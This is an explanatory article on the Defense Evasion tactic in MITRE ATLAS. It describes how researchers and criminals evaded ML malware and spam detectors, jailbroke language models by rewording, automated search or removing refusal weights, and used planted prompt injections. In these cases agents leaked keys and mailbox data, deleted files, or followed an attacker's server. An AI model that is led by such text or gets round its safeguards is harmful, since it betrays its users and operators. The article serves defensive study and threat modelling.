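# Defense Evasion in MITRE ATLAS: how attackers bypass machine-learning security classifiers and language-model guardrails

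## What does the Defense Evasion tactic cover?

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on artificial-intelligence systems, published by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. ATLAS copies the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's older, much larger and better-known catalogue of how intruders behave inside ordinary computer networks. Defenders use both catalogues to give attacks common names and to identify which ones they would miss. Cunningham (2026), a programme manager at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes work on rehearsing ATLAS attacks with Caldera, MITRE's software for simulating intruders.

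Defense Evasion is one of the sixteen tactics ATLAS uses to classify the steps of an attack. It covers the methods attackers use to avoid detection or get past a safeguard. Examples include disguising malware so that a machine-learning scanner classifies it as harmless, and wording a request so that a chatbot answers a question it would normally refuse.

The catalogue began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix, which MITRE and Microsoft released with Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, the University of Toronto and others. More organisations joined in 2021, according to Law's glossary at the University of South Australia, and the second version took the present name, Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems (ATLAS). Most of the early attacks target models that sort or recognise things, such as malware detectors, a spam filter and face recognition.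 Prompt injection and jailbreaks, the two best-known attacks on language models, were added only in October 2023. The catalogue has since grown quickly, from 15 tactics and 33 case studies in the September 2025 release (MITRE's *Updates*, 2025) to 16 tactics and 68 case studies in the July 2026 file (MITRE, 2026).

### How ATLAS describes an attack

A tactic is the attacker's purpose at one step of an attack, and a technique is a method for achieving it. Some techniques have narrower variants called sub-techniques. Fourteen of ATLAS's sixteen tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK, including Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Exfiltration (getting stolen data out) and Impact (doing the damage). The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access covers any way of reaching the model, and AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a stand-in for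 the target and practising attacks on it.

A case study describes one attack step by step. Each step has a technique, a tactic and a sentence or two on what happened. MITRE classifies the case as an exercise if researchers staged the attack, and as an incident if a real adversary carried it out.

ATLAS assigns tactics to the individual steps of an attack, so a case study that includes a Defense Evasion step need not be mainly about evasion. In a June 2026 exercise, for example, Microsoft researchers got an AI coding assistant that runs automatically on the code-sharing site GitHub to reveal a secret key. The case study has eleven steps. ATLAS labels studying the assistant's source code as Reconnaissance, putting hostile text where the assistant would fetch it as Initial Access, and the model's treatment of that text as instructions as Execution. It labels only the next step, in which the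 wording of the request overcame the model's tendency to refuse to print a key, as Defense Evasion.

ATLAS also lists mitigations, which are defensive measures linked to the techniques they should hinder. The notes on these links can give little detail. For example, the entire note on model hardening for the technique Evade AI Model is "Hardened models are more difficult to evade."

Since September 2025, every technique has also had a maturity grade, which MITRE defines as "the level of evidence behind the technique's use". Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated means researchers have made it work against a realistic system, and Realized means a real adversary has used it.

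These grades may understate real-world use. MITRE grades deepfake-assisted phishing (fraud using synthetic voices or video) as only Feasible, although its own entry for the technique cites a reported loss of $25 million at the engineering firm Arup. Presumably the grades reflect only the case studies that MITRE has written up. If so, a grade shows the minimum that attackers have done with a technique.

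### Classifiers, guardrails, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A security classifier is a trained model that labels files, messages or network traffic as malicious or harmless. Typically it computes a score from features of the input, such as the strings inside a file or the words in an email, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The model learns how to score inputs from examples, and some of the features it relies on merely happened to accompany malicious inputs in the training data. An attacker can therefore lower the score by changing those features and leaving the working part of the malware alone. Researchers call the result an adversarial input, meaning an input altered so that a model mislabels it but it still does what the attacker wants.

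Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have guardrails, which are safeguards that stop a model from giving prohibited output or taking prohibited actions. Developers build some guardrails into the model by training it to refuse some requests, and place others around it, such as filters on its input and output. An agent is a language model with tools that let it, for example, send email or run code. Its guardrails also include rules about which tools it may use and when it must ask a person first.

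A jailbreak usually means an input that makes a language model act against its guardrails. MITRE's entry also covers changes to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which anyone who has downloaded an open model can edit.

Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as instructions against the wishes of the application's operator or user. The attacker may type it in directly or plant it in a web page, email or document that the model later reads. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it should process as one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which is which.

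People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, and many attacks combine them, but either can occur alone. Someone who persuades a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon has jailbroken it, even if no hidden document is involved. An email that causes an assistant to forward its owner's calendar to a stranger is a prompt injection, and it may not need a jailbreak, because developers don't train models to refuse to forward calendars.

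### The definition and the list

MITRE defines Defense Evasion as an adversary "trying to avoid being detected by AI-enabled security software", and the definition's only example is malware detectors. The July 2026 ATLAS file lists fifteen techniques and one sub-technique under this tactic, but most of them have little to do with such software.

| Technique | What the attacker does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
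| Evade AI Model (T0015) | Alters an input, or fakes one with a deepfake, so that a model misreads it | Realized |
| LLM Jailbreak (T0054) | Gets a language model to act against its guardrails | Realized |
| LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (T0067) | Makes a model's answer look trustworthy through its tone, links or suggested next steps | Demonstrated |
| Citations (T0067.000, a sub-technique of T0067) | Has the model cite wrong, invented or attacker-supplied sources | Demonstrated |
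| LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068) | Hides a prompt injection from people and filters, for instance in invisible text or in an image | Demonstrated |
| False RAG Entry Injection (T0071) | Plants text in a document that the model will look up, so that the model takes it for a separate document | Demonstrated |
| Impersonation (T0073) | Poses as a trusted person or organisation | Realized |
| Masquerading (T0074) | Gives a malicious file or service a legitimate-looking name, type or location | Realized |
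| Corrupt AI Model (T0076) | Damages a malicious model file so that a scanner cannot load it, though its code can still run | Realized |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) | Changes an agent's settings, for instance to switch off human approval | Demonstrated |
| Manipulate User LLM Chat History (T0092) | Edits or deletes chat messages to cover the attacker's tracks | Demonstrated |
| Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (T0094) | Makes planted instructions wait for a later message or keyword, to get around controls on the current one | Demonstrated |
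| Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion (T0097) | Has malware check for an analyst's test environment and hide its purpose there | Realized |
| Exploitation for Defense Evasion (T0107) | Uses a software bug to bypass or disable a security feature | Demonstrated |
| AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109) | Publishes a harmless component, waits for people to adopt it, then ships a malicious update | Realized |
| AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (T0111) | Builds up downloads, stars and a credible history around a component that is or will become malicious | Demonstrated |

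Seven of the sixteen entries have the grade Realized and nine Demonstrated. None is merely Feasible.

Evade AI Model is the only entry that fully fits the definition. In several others, the attacker deceives a person, such as a user who trusts an answer with footnotes or a developer who installs a package after seeing that it has thousands of downloads. A corrupt model file evades a scanner that may not use AI at all. A jailbreak attacks the AI itself and doesn't require a separate security product to be present. Four entries (Impersonation, Masquerading, Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion and Exploitation for Defense Evasion) also refer to techniques in ATT&CK and could appear in an account of almost any computer intrusion.

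The dates in the file largely explain the mismatch. MITRE created the tactic in January 2022, when Evade AI Model was the only one of the sixteen entries that existed, and last revised the definition on 9 April 2025. Ten of the sixteen entries were added after that revision, under a heading that dates from the era of malware detectors. A definition that would better fit the current entries is that the attacker is trying to get past whatever would otherwise notice or stop the attack, whether that is a classifier, a guardrail, an ordinary scanner or a person.

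### How often it occurs, and why the labels overlap

Of the 68 case studies, 33 have at least one Defense Evasion step. Nine cases have a step labeled LLM Prompt Obfuscation, eight have one labeled LLM Jailbreak, and six have one labeled Evade AI Model. One case can include more than one of these techniques, so the figures do not add up to a number of attacks. By this count, Evade AI Model, the technique that matches the tactic's definition, is less common than two techniques aimed at language models.

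But the counts depend on how MITRE labelled each step, and the same technique can fall under different tactics. Evade AI Model, the clearest example, appears in eleven of the first sixteen case studies, four times as Defense Evasion, six times as Impact and once as Initial Access. Some of these labels make sense. When fraudsters fooled the face recognition that guarded a tax system, the evasion gave them access, so Initial Access is the natural label. When researchers made a translation service produce vulgar output, the label was Impact because the output itself was the harm.

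Other choices are harder to follow. MITRE labels the evasion of Proofpoint's commercial spam filter as Impact, although getting malicious email past a security classifier is a clear case of Defense Evasion. The count of six therefore understates how much the catalogue contains on fooling security classifiers. The labeling also means that a technique's maturity grade can't be tied to one tactic. Evade AI Model is graded Realized, and real criminals used it in the tax fraud, but they used it to gain access.

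MITRE puts a jailbreak under Defense Evasion when the attacker wants the model to reveal information or write something harmful, and under Privilege Escalation, the tactic of gaining higher permissions, when the attacker wants an agent to use tools on their behalf. The Defense Evasion list does not include prompt injection itself, but it does include hiding an injection, which it calls LLM Prompt Obfuscation. In the GitHub exercise, prompt injection appears under Execution because that was the step at which the attacker's instructions began to run. A case study can therefore rely entirely on prompt injection and add nothing to the Defense Evasion count if the attacker did not disguise the text.

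### The split in ATT&CK

ATLAS took the name Defense Evasion from ATT&CK, which has since dropped it. ATT&CK version 19, released on 28 April 2026, split the tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month describes the split as one of the biggest changes in the release.

Stealth and Defense Impairment differ in what the attacker intends. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), Stealth covers attackers who hide or blend in with normal activity, so that the security tools keep running but fail to detect them. Defense Impairment covers attackers who attack the tools themselves, for example by shutting them down or deleting logs. Some techniques appear under both. The distinction seems useful for defenders because a tool that has gone silent is itself a warning sign, while a tool that runs normally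 and reports nothing is not.

The July 2026 ATLAS file, three months later, kept the old name and still pointed to ATT&CK's tactic number TA0005. That number now belongs to Stealth, while Defense Impairment has a new one, TA0112, as D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* explains. Anyone who follows the ATLAS reference therefore arrives at Stealth and could easily miss Defense Impairment, the other half of the old tactic. MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, so both the heading and the list of sixteen may have changed since July. ATT&CK is also expanding into the area ATLAS covers. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October announces AI-focused techniques in version 20, and 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, a Japanese news report, lists prompt injection and data theft through AI agents among the additions.

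Much of the ATLAS list would fit the same division between stealth and impairment. Masquerading, LLM Prompt Obfuscation and Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion are forms of stealth. Modify AI Agent Configuration looks like impairment when the attacker switches off a safety setting, as does Manipulate User LLM Chat History when the attacker deletes the record of what happened. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Editing a model's weights to remove its refusals is clearly impairment, and disguising a request to get it past an input filter is clearly stealth. But the most common kind of jailbreak is a persuasive request in ordinary language, which the model processes in full and then answers. This kind is hard to place in either category, because nobody has switched the guardrail off and the attacker may not have hidden anything. The operator's logs can contain the whole exchange in plain text.

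## How have attackers got malware and spam past machine-learning detectors?

The usual method is to add or remove material that changes a detector's score without changing what the malware or spam does. MITRE files this under the technique Evade AI Model. Most documented cases are exercises in which security researchers evaded a commercial product or a close copy of one. MITRE records fewer attempts by real attackers to evade such detectors, and those attempts are cruder.

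### Evasion as a search

A detector scores each input and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. The attacker starts with a malicious input that triggers the alarm and looks for an altered version that scores below the threshold but still does its job, meaning the malware still runs or the spam still carries its link.

Research on image classifiers usually sets a different condition, that *x'* stay within some small distance of *x*. Raff, Benaroch and Farris give this standard definition in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025). Malware authors are freer to add large amounts of junk, because nobody looks through a program's bytes before running it. But they have to be more careful when changing the working part, since a careless change breaks the program, while a picture with a few altered pixels is still recognisable.

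Suppose a spam filter adds up a weight for each word in an email and blocks anything that scores 5 or more. (The words and numbers here are invented.)

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| free | +3 |
| prize | +2 |
| click | +2 |
| meeting | −1 |
| agenda | −2 |

A spam email containing "free", "prize" and "click" scores 7, so the filter blocks it. Deleting all three words would lower the score to 0 but also remove the offer. Adding "agenda" and "meeting" instead lowers the score to 7 − 2 − 1 = 4, and the email gets through with its offer intact. The filter gives those words negative weights because they were common in the legitimate mail it learned from, but spammers can use them too. Real detectors use far more features and are rarely this simple, but many have the same weakness.

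### What the attacker needs to know

In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the model. If the model gives each feature a single weight, the attacker can read the weights directly. For a neural network, the attacker computes the gradient, which is how much the score would change with a small change in each feature, and then changes the features that affect the score most.

An attacker who can only submit inputs can learn much the same by comparing results. If the filter returns its scores, and the spam scores 7 without "agenda" and 5 with it, the word lowers the score by 2. If the filter returns only "blocked" or "delivered", each attempt reveals less, and the attacker has to experiment with emails close to the threshold. This takes more queries, and a burst of odd queries may attract attention.

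Training a proxy model avoids most of that exposure. The attacker collects the target's verdicts on many inputs, trains a model to reproduce them, and searches for evasive inputs on this copy, where the number of attempts is unlimited and the defender can't see them. Only the finished input goes to the real detector. However, the two models may not make the same mistakes, so an input that fools the copy can fail against the real detector. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attacks prepared with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with perfect knowledge.

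Finally, a person who knows roughly what a detector looks for can edit the input by hand. This is quite common.

### Cylance: a second model that could overrule the first

In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found that appending a particular string to malicious files got them past Cylance's antivirus software. MITRE records the attack in six steps.

The researchers first read what Cylance had disclosed about its detector in talks and patent submissions. They also had the product and turned on its detailed logging, which showed how the software scored a file's reputation and combined its models. From the scores, they worked out which attributes raised or lowered a file's reputation. They discovered a model that could override the main one. If it classified a file as good, the software let the file through regardless of the main model's result. The researchers then manually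 added attributes of known good files to malware.

The override made the search much easier by giving attackers a second way to get a file past the detector. They could either bring the main model's score below the threshold or trigger the override, whichever was easier. Raff and colleagues describe the override as a whitelist for avoiding false alarms, which matter in antivirus software because blocking a legitimate program can do real damage. But Cylance's override relied on features that anyone could copy into a file.

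The string was also universal, meaning it worked on different malicious files. An attacker who had it would not need to repeat the research or even understand it.

Raff and colleagues point out that this was a rediscovery. Lowd and Meek had described "good word" attacks on spam filters in 2005, and researchers had since proposed several defences. Raff and colleagues write that Cylance's fix reportedly included robust machine learning (models built to resist adversarial inputs). They consider it one of the few remedies that could have worked, because an antivirus company sells its detector to home users, so any attacker can get a copy to study.

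### Proofpoint: scores in the email headers

The attack on Proofpoint's email filter, also from 2019, is the clearest example of using a proxy model. Researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that the filter left its scores in each email's headers, the technical lines that most people never see. Anyone who could send mail through the filter and read the result could therefore collect examples of how it scored different text.

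The researchers sent many emails through the filter and recorded the scores in the headers. Each email had several scores, so they chose to predict the one most closely related to the rest. It ran from about 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer mail. They then trained a small neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, ignoring word order. This gave them a working copy of the part of the filter that produced the score.

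They searched the copy offline for words that raised or lowered the score, then used the results to write malicious emails that received good scores from the real filter. MITRE labels this last step Impact instead of Defense Evasion.

MITRE writes that the researchers bypassed the live system. But Raff and colleagues, citing Proofpoint's own response, write that the researchers had not attacked several other parts of the detection system, so the system as a whole still worked and the risk was low. Neither account gives the share of malicious emails that reached an inbox, which would settle how serious the attack was. It seems safe to conclude that the researchers beat the model whose scores they had copied, but it is less clear whether they beat the whole product.

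### Three tests by security companies on their own kind of detector

In 2021, Kaspersky researchers attacked one of the company's own malware detectors. On the user's computer, the product extracted features from each file and sent them to a model in the cloud, so an outsider could take apart the feature extractor but could not see the model. The researchers took the extractor apart and learned that the model used information from the file's header, sections and text strings. They scanned a collection of malware and clean files with the product, trained a proxy model on its verdicts, and wrote a gradient-based program that altered malware until the proxy classified it as clean. Most of the altered files then got past the real detector, according to MITRE, whose record gives no exact rate. The case suggests that hiding a model on a server gives limited protection if the attacker knows which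 features it uses.

Palo Alto Networks ran two similar tests, which MITRE dates to 2020. One targeted a detector of command-and-control traffic, the messages between malware on an infected computer and the person operating it. The researchers trained a model on headers from about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious web requests. It caught about 99% of the malicious requests and raised false alarms on about 0.01% of the harmless ones. The researchers then removed header fields that command-and-control traffic does not usually need and used the model's responses to queries to adjust the result. Despite its accuracy on ordinary traffic, the model rated the altered traffic harmless with over 80% confidence.

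The company's other test concerned botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one operator. Many botnets generate large numbers of domain names by formula, so that blocking one domain does not cut the computers off from their operator. Researchers have trained models to recognise such names. Palo Alto Networks tested a public model on about 50 million names from 64 botnet families, and its detection rate was above 70% on only 16 of them. After the researchers inserted a single string into each name, the rate fell below 25% on all 16. The change would take a real operator almost no effort, since the operator writes the formula used on both ends and doesn't need the names to look like anything in particular.

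MITRE lists Palo Alto Networks' products as the targets of both tests, but the detection rates were measured on the stand-in and the public model. MITRE writes that the domain-name trick evades "most" detectors of this type, but gives no figures for any others.

### What real attackers have done

The best evidence from real attackers concerns phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In December 2022 the Norton Research Group found suspicious pages in the logs of a commercial detector that classified pages by their appearance. The attackers had altered companies' logos in simple ways, apparently by hand, and this fooled the model that compared pages with known brands. But the detector combined that model's output with the output of several others, including one that checked for input forms, and the others caught the pages.

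Cylance also used more than one model, but fooling its override model was enough to get a file through, whereas no single model in the phishing detector could let a page through on its own. The phishing case cannot show how often attackers fool every component at once, because those pages would look harmless in the logs.

In June 2025 Check Point Research reported on Skynet, malware that someone had uploaded from the Netherlands to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. It contained a prompt injection, apparently meant to persuade any language model analysing the code to report that it was harmless. The injection was crude and failed on the models that Check Point tested. The malware was also unfinished. It collected files but printed them to the screen instead of sending them anywhere. MITRE classifies Skynet as an incident, though nothing in the record shows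 that it harmed anyone. A prompt injection is easy to add to a program because the processor never executes the text, so others will probably try better ones.

### Do attackers need adversarial machine learning?

Apruzzese and colleagues summed up the sceptical view in the title of their 2023 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, which MITRE cites for the phishing case. Raff and colleagues, writing from the defender's side, argue that most companies have no immediate need for robust models.

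Raff and colleagues' main reason is that attackers usually have easier options. Malware writers can use cheap, widely available "packing" tools, which scramble a program's contents until it runs. They write that packing is an easier way past all modern antivirus products than crafting adversarial inputs. An attacker who knows everything about a company's model has probably already broken into its network, and can do more direct damage there. Raff and colleagues also examined eight supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS, and found that many were academic demonstrations, had no obvious motive, or were preventable by ordinary security measures.

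Training a robust model also takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as training a normal one, according to Raff and colleagues, and robust models tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Both problems arise because a robust model has to give up features that merely accompany malicious inputs, even though those features are often useful when nobody is manipulating them.

They express the trade-off in a simple model. Let *A* be the normal model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are adversarial. Assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, and that the robust model handles an attack as well as any other input. If *k* is the cost of missing an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error, the robust model is worth having, before training costs, when

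*k* · *p* · (*A* − *z*) > (1 − *p*) · *z*

The left side is the harm avoided by stopping attacks, and the right side is the harm from the robust model's extra mistakes on everything else. If both kinds of error are equally harmful (*k* = 1), this reduces to *pA* > *z*. In Raff and colleagues' example, the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are adversarial, so the robust model's accuracy must drop by less than 0.95 percentage points and stay above 94.05%.

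The result depends on *k* and *p*. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss under the same formula is about 8.7 points. If it is a hundred times as harmful but only one input in 10,000 is adversarial, the limit is again about 0.94. Both numbers are hard to estimate for a malware detector, because one missed file can be disastrous but nearly all the files it scans are harmless. Raff and colleagues recognise that some errors can be orders of magnitude more harmful than others, and that robust models can then make sense.

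One good reply to the sceptics is that attackers can evade a model without computing gradients. The phishing attackers fooled a model by editing logos, and Skylight bypassed Cylance by hand. Of the five exercises above, only Kaspersky's clearly used gradients. So even if the slogan is right about how criminals work, it may give little comfort to someone who runs a detector.

The Cylance attack is an exception to the claim that attackers rarely know the model well. Raff and colleagues rate evasion as "realistic" for attackers with partial knowledge and "impractical" for those with full knowledge, yet they place this attack in the full-knowledge category. It was practical because the researchers could obtain the product and study it at leisure. Raff and colleagues accept this exception, and say robustness helps most when models run on users' machines or after a theft of company data. An antivirus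 maker is therefore a poor example of the average company, which is the subject of their argument.

The comparison with packing could also change. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest route left as companies improve their ordinary security. They say that governments, banks and companies that supply models for other firms' products, in particular, should prepare now. AI agents that can write and test code may speed up the shift to adversarial attacks, since much of the work in these cases was trial and error.

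On balance, the sceptics seem right that most companies should start with problems that are cheaper to fix, but the evidence suggests the opposite for companies that sell detectors.

### Defences

MITRE links seven mitigations to Evade AI Model. Deepfake detection and the use of several physical sensors have little to do with malware or spam. Cleaning up inputs before the model sees them, for instance by compressing or removing noise, suits images better than programs, which may stop working if a defender alters them. The other four are more relevant:

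- hardening the model, for example by training it on adversarial inputs with the correct labels;
- combining several different models;
- detecting adversarial inputs, or the unusual series of queries that attackers use to develop them;
- regular attacks by the defender's own testers, which MITRE added in July 2026.

MITRE gives no measurements of how much any of these mitigations helps. It advises combining models so that an input that fools one model cannot control the result, a condition Cylance's design did not meet.

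The list omits some of the most useful defences because MITRE links them to techniques attackers use to prepare, such as training a proxy model. One is to give out less detail about a model's outputs, which is relevant to Proofpoint because its filter revealed its scores. Another is to limit the number of queries, although MITRE warns that this may not stop attacks that need few queries or run on an offline copy. For a design like Kaspersky's, MITRE suggests computing the features in the cloud as well, so that attackers cannot reverse-engineer the extractor. However, users would then have to upload their files.

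Raff and colleagues also suggest defenses that don't require a robust model. A company can retrain its model regularly, so that an evasive input soon stops working, or add hand-written rules that are hard to get around. They also recommend having experts check a random sample of the model's decisions to put a rough upper limit on *p*, which most companies otherwise have to guess.

When a company does need a robust model, they advise designing it around the particular problem. Their example for malware is a 2019 defence by Fleshman, Raff and others that uses non-negative networks, which they describe as effective for several years. In these networks, a feature can count as evidence that a file is malicious, but never that it is harmless. The invented spam filter could do the same by dropping its negative weights for "meeting" and "agenda". The spam would then score 7 however many innocent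 words the spammer added, and a universal string like the one that beat Cylance would have no effect. The filter would lose some accuracy on ordinary mail, because it could no longer use those words to recognise legitimate messages. It would also not stop a spammer who removes or disguises the suspicious words, much as packing hides suspicious features in malware.

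## How have attackers got past the guardrails of language models?

Attackers mostly reword a prohibited request until neither the model nor the filters around it block it. ATLAS calls this technique LLM Jailbreak, and eight of its case studies include such a step under Defense Evasion. Seven are exercises, and the eighth is an incident in which a criminal group sold access to Microsoft's AI services and helped its customers make sexual images of celebrities. In several of the eight, the attacker also needed something more ordinary, such as stolen credentials or a tool that ran outside its sandbox.

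### The safeguards and how they fail

The first safeguard is training. Developers train the model on examples of requests it should refuse, and it learns to refuse similar ones. It does this less reliably when a request looks different from the examples, and MITRE lists nine common ways to exploit this weakness. Some give the request a respectable purpose, such as fiction or teaching. Others change its form, for example by translating it or demanding the answer in a rigid format. In a "crescendo" attack, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards the prohibited one in small steps, so that no single message stands out.

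Attackers can also use software to search for jailbreaks. Some programs automate the manual strategies, while others adjust a string of text until the model complies. The resulting string tends to be gibberish. When the attacker has the model's weights, this second method is similar to the gradient attacks on malware detectors.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a paper MITRE cites, found that refusal depends largely on one pattern in the model's internal activity, which an attacker can suppress. People share models altered in this way on public sites. The other safeguards don't help, because someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave them out.

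The next guardrail is the system instructions, in which the company behind an application tells the model what it may do. Later text can override them, for the same reason that prompt injection works. In its report on the GitHub exercise, Microsoft (2026) recommends them only as an additional layer that makes an agent more predictable and blocks simple attacks.

Filters check the model's input and output. Many are classifiers, so attackers can evade them much as they evade a spam filter. They also tend to be simpler than the model they protect, since they have to run on every message. A filter may therefore miss a disguised request that the model can still process correctly.

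Finally, an agent's software can limit which tools the model may use and what those tools can access. These limits are ordinary code, so an attacker cannot remove them by persuading the model. They fail when the designers have overlooked a way around them.

### How a jailbreak differs from evading a classifier

To succeed, a jailbreak has to get a language model to do the work the attacker wants, as well as prevent a refusal. The model may agree to help and then give an answer that is vague or wrong. A malware detector, by contrast, only produces a verdict, so the attacker can check whether an evasion worked by seeing whether the file gets through and still runs.

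The success of an attack on a guardrail is hard to measure because someone has to judge whether the model's answer is useful. Two studies with different standards can report very different success rates for the same attack. Results also vary by chance, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it on the next attempt.

Attackers can alter a request to a language model more freely than they can alter malware. Altered malware must still work, but a request only has to remain clear enough for the model to understand. There are usually many ways to say the same thing, and developers cannot train a model on all of them.

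### Storm-2139: a business built on stolen accounts

A network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 sold illicit access to generative AI services, including the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives Microsoft's customers access to OpenAI's models. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' access keys to generate prohibited content. The keys had come from public websites, where customers had presumably exposed them by mistake.

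Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into three groups. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted it and sold it at various prices, and users generated the images. The network also supplied detailed instructions for producing prohibited material. A tip sent to Microsoft's lawyers mentioned a service with more than 3,500 users, but the figure may not be reliable because suspected members were blaming one another at the time.

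MITRE writes that the group got past the filters by repeatedly rewording blocked requests. An attacker can use the same kind of search against a spam filter that returns only "blocked" or "delivered". The stolen keys probably made the group's attempts much easier, since the keys' owners would face the bills and any suspension. Neither account gives the share of requests that got through.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, the complaint stayed sealed until mid-January 2025. People on the group's channels then speculated about who the defendants were, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers.

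In February 2025 Microsoft amended the complaint to name four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and it was preparing referrals to law enforcement. By then, the suit had disrupted the service but had not produced a final judgment. teiss reports evidence that the group also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google services.

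This is the only incident among the eight, so the technique's grade of Realized is probably based on it. It is good evidence that criminals will pay for jailbroken access, but weaker evidence of how hard the filters were to beat, since the group had other people's accounts and could keep trying.

### Claude Code: a secret that the agent could read

The GitHub exercise involved Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically when, for example, someone reports a bug or proposes a change to a project. The agent reads what the person wrote, and on a public project that person can be anyone. The agent runs on a temporary computer that may hold passwords and access keys.

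Anthropic had anticipated part of the danger, so the agent could run shell commands in a sandbox (an isolated environment) from which the software had removed the secrets. But the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, as part of the main program, and could open a system file containing that program's settings, including the project's Anthropic key. Microsoft confirmed the fault in a test project with secret removal switched on.

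The attack still had to get past two other safeguards. Claude would probably have refused to print something it recognised as a key, and GitHub automatically hides text that matches the format of known keys. The researchers got past both by planting text that made the task look routine and had Claude alter the key before printing it, in a way they could easily reverse. An attacker could then have collected the key from a public comment, a web request or a log, depending on the project's settings.

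Microsoft reported the fault on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by blocking the file-reading tool from some sensitive system files. Even if someone persuades Claude to look for the key, the tool will no longer open the file that had exposed it. However, a secret stored outside the blocked files could still be exposed.

The researchers found the fault by giving an AI model the agent's source code and directing its analysis. The model had earlier probed the system from outside for an hour, which produced nothing useful. As with Cylance's antivirus software, being able to study the product was a large advantage.

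This was an exercise, but Microsoft began the research after seeing people attempt prompt injections against AI agents in public GitHub projects. In one attempt, the attacker got an agent to propose adding malicious code to a copy of a well-known documentation project. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using the copy to test which attacks worked.

### The other six cases

All six are exercises. The table shows how the hostile text reached the model, since this affects who can stop it.

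| Case | Target | Type and route | Safeguard that failed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS0041 | Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding assistants | Exercise; planted in a shared settings file | The model's caution about adding unexplained code | Web pages written by the assistant contained an attacker's script |
| CS0046 | Claude Computer Use, an agent that operates a computer | Exercise; planted in a PDF | Refusal to run disguised commands | The agent deleted the computer's files |
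| CS0051 | OpenClaw, a personal assistant | Exercise; planted in a web page | The model's safety training, through text that imitated its own reasoning | The agent ran a script and then took orders from the researchers' server |
| CS0052 | Applications built with common language-model software | Exercise; typed in directly | Refusal, in those applications where the model refused | The researchers took control of the computer running the application |
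| CS0063 | Google Gemini | Exercise; planted in a calendar invitation or email | The model's normal limits on what it writes | Abusive or promotional replies; other steps operated home devices and leaked data |
| CS0066 | ChatGPT connected to an email account | Exercise; planted in an email | A restriction on building web addresses | ChatGPT leaked data from the mailbox |

In case study CS0052, researchers found 20 faults that could let an attacker run code, spread across 11 software packages for building language-model applications. They needed a jailbreak only where the model refused. MITRE calls those jailbreaks "lightweight", which suggests that the refusals were easy to get past.

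In response to reports of CS0041, GitHub began warning users about files with hidden characters, while Cursor said the risk was the users' responsibility.

### Most of these jailbreaks relied on prompt injection

In six of the eight cases, counting the GitHub exercise, the text reached the model through planted content. The exceptions are Storm-2139 and CS0052. MITRE's labels give a slightly lower count because MITRE classifies CS0041 as a direct injection, even though the text was in a file the victim got from someone else.

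A defender's options depend on who sends the text. If a user jailbreaks a chatbot, the provider can limit the user's attempts or close the account. If an attacker sends the text in an email, the account belongs to the victim, so closing it would only add to the harm. The victim may never see the text, and has no reason to expect that asking the chatbot to summarize an inbox could be dangerous.

Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a filter can learn to recognise them. But sending a file or running a command is normal work for an agent and becomes a problem when the wrong person asks for it, which a filter that checks only for harmful subjects can easily miss.

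### Is "jailbreak" always the right word?

The label fits CS0066 poorly. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from building or changing web addresses, because an attacker could use such addresses to smuggle out data. The researchers supplied a set of finished addresses, and ChatGPT revealed the data by its choice of which ones to open, while technically complying with the restriction.

MITRE defines the technique broadly enough to include this, since it covers inputs that make a model "circumvent" its guardrails. The broad definition has some merit, because the attacker used text to get past the operator's safeguard and the damage was the same as if the model had ignored a rule.

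But the narrower meaning seems more useful, because it shows what needs fixing. If a model fails to refuse when it should, its developer can train it further or improve the filters. In CS0066 the rule itself was inadequate, and a model that followed it perfectly would still have leaked the data. Calling this a tool-restriction bypass would make the difference clear. The GitHub exercise involved both problems, and ATLAS handles it better by recording the persuasion and the use of the file-reading tool as separate steps.

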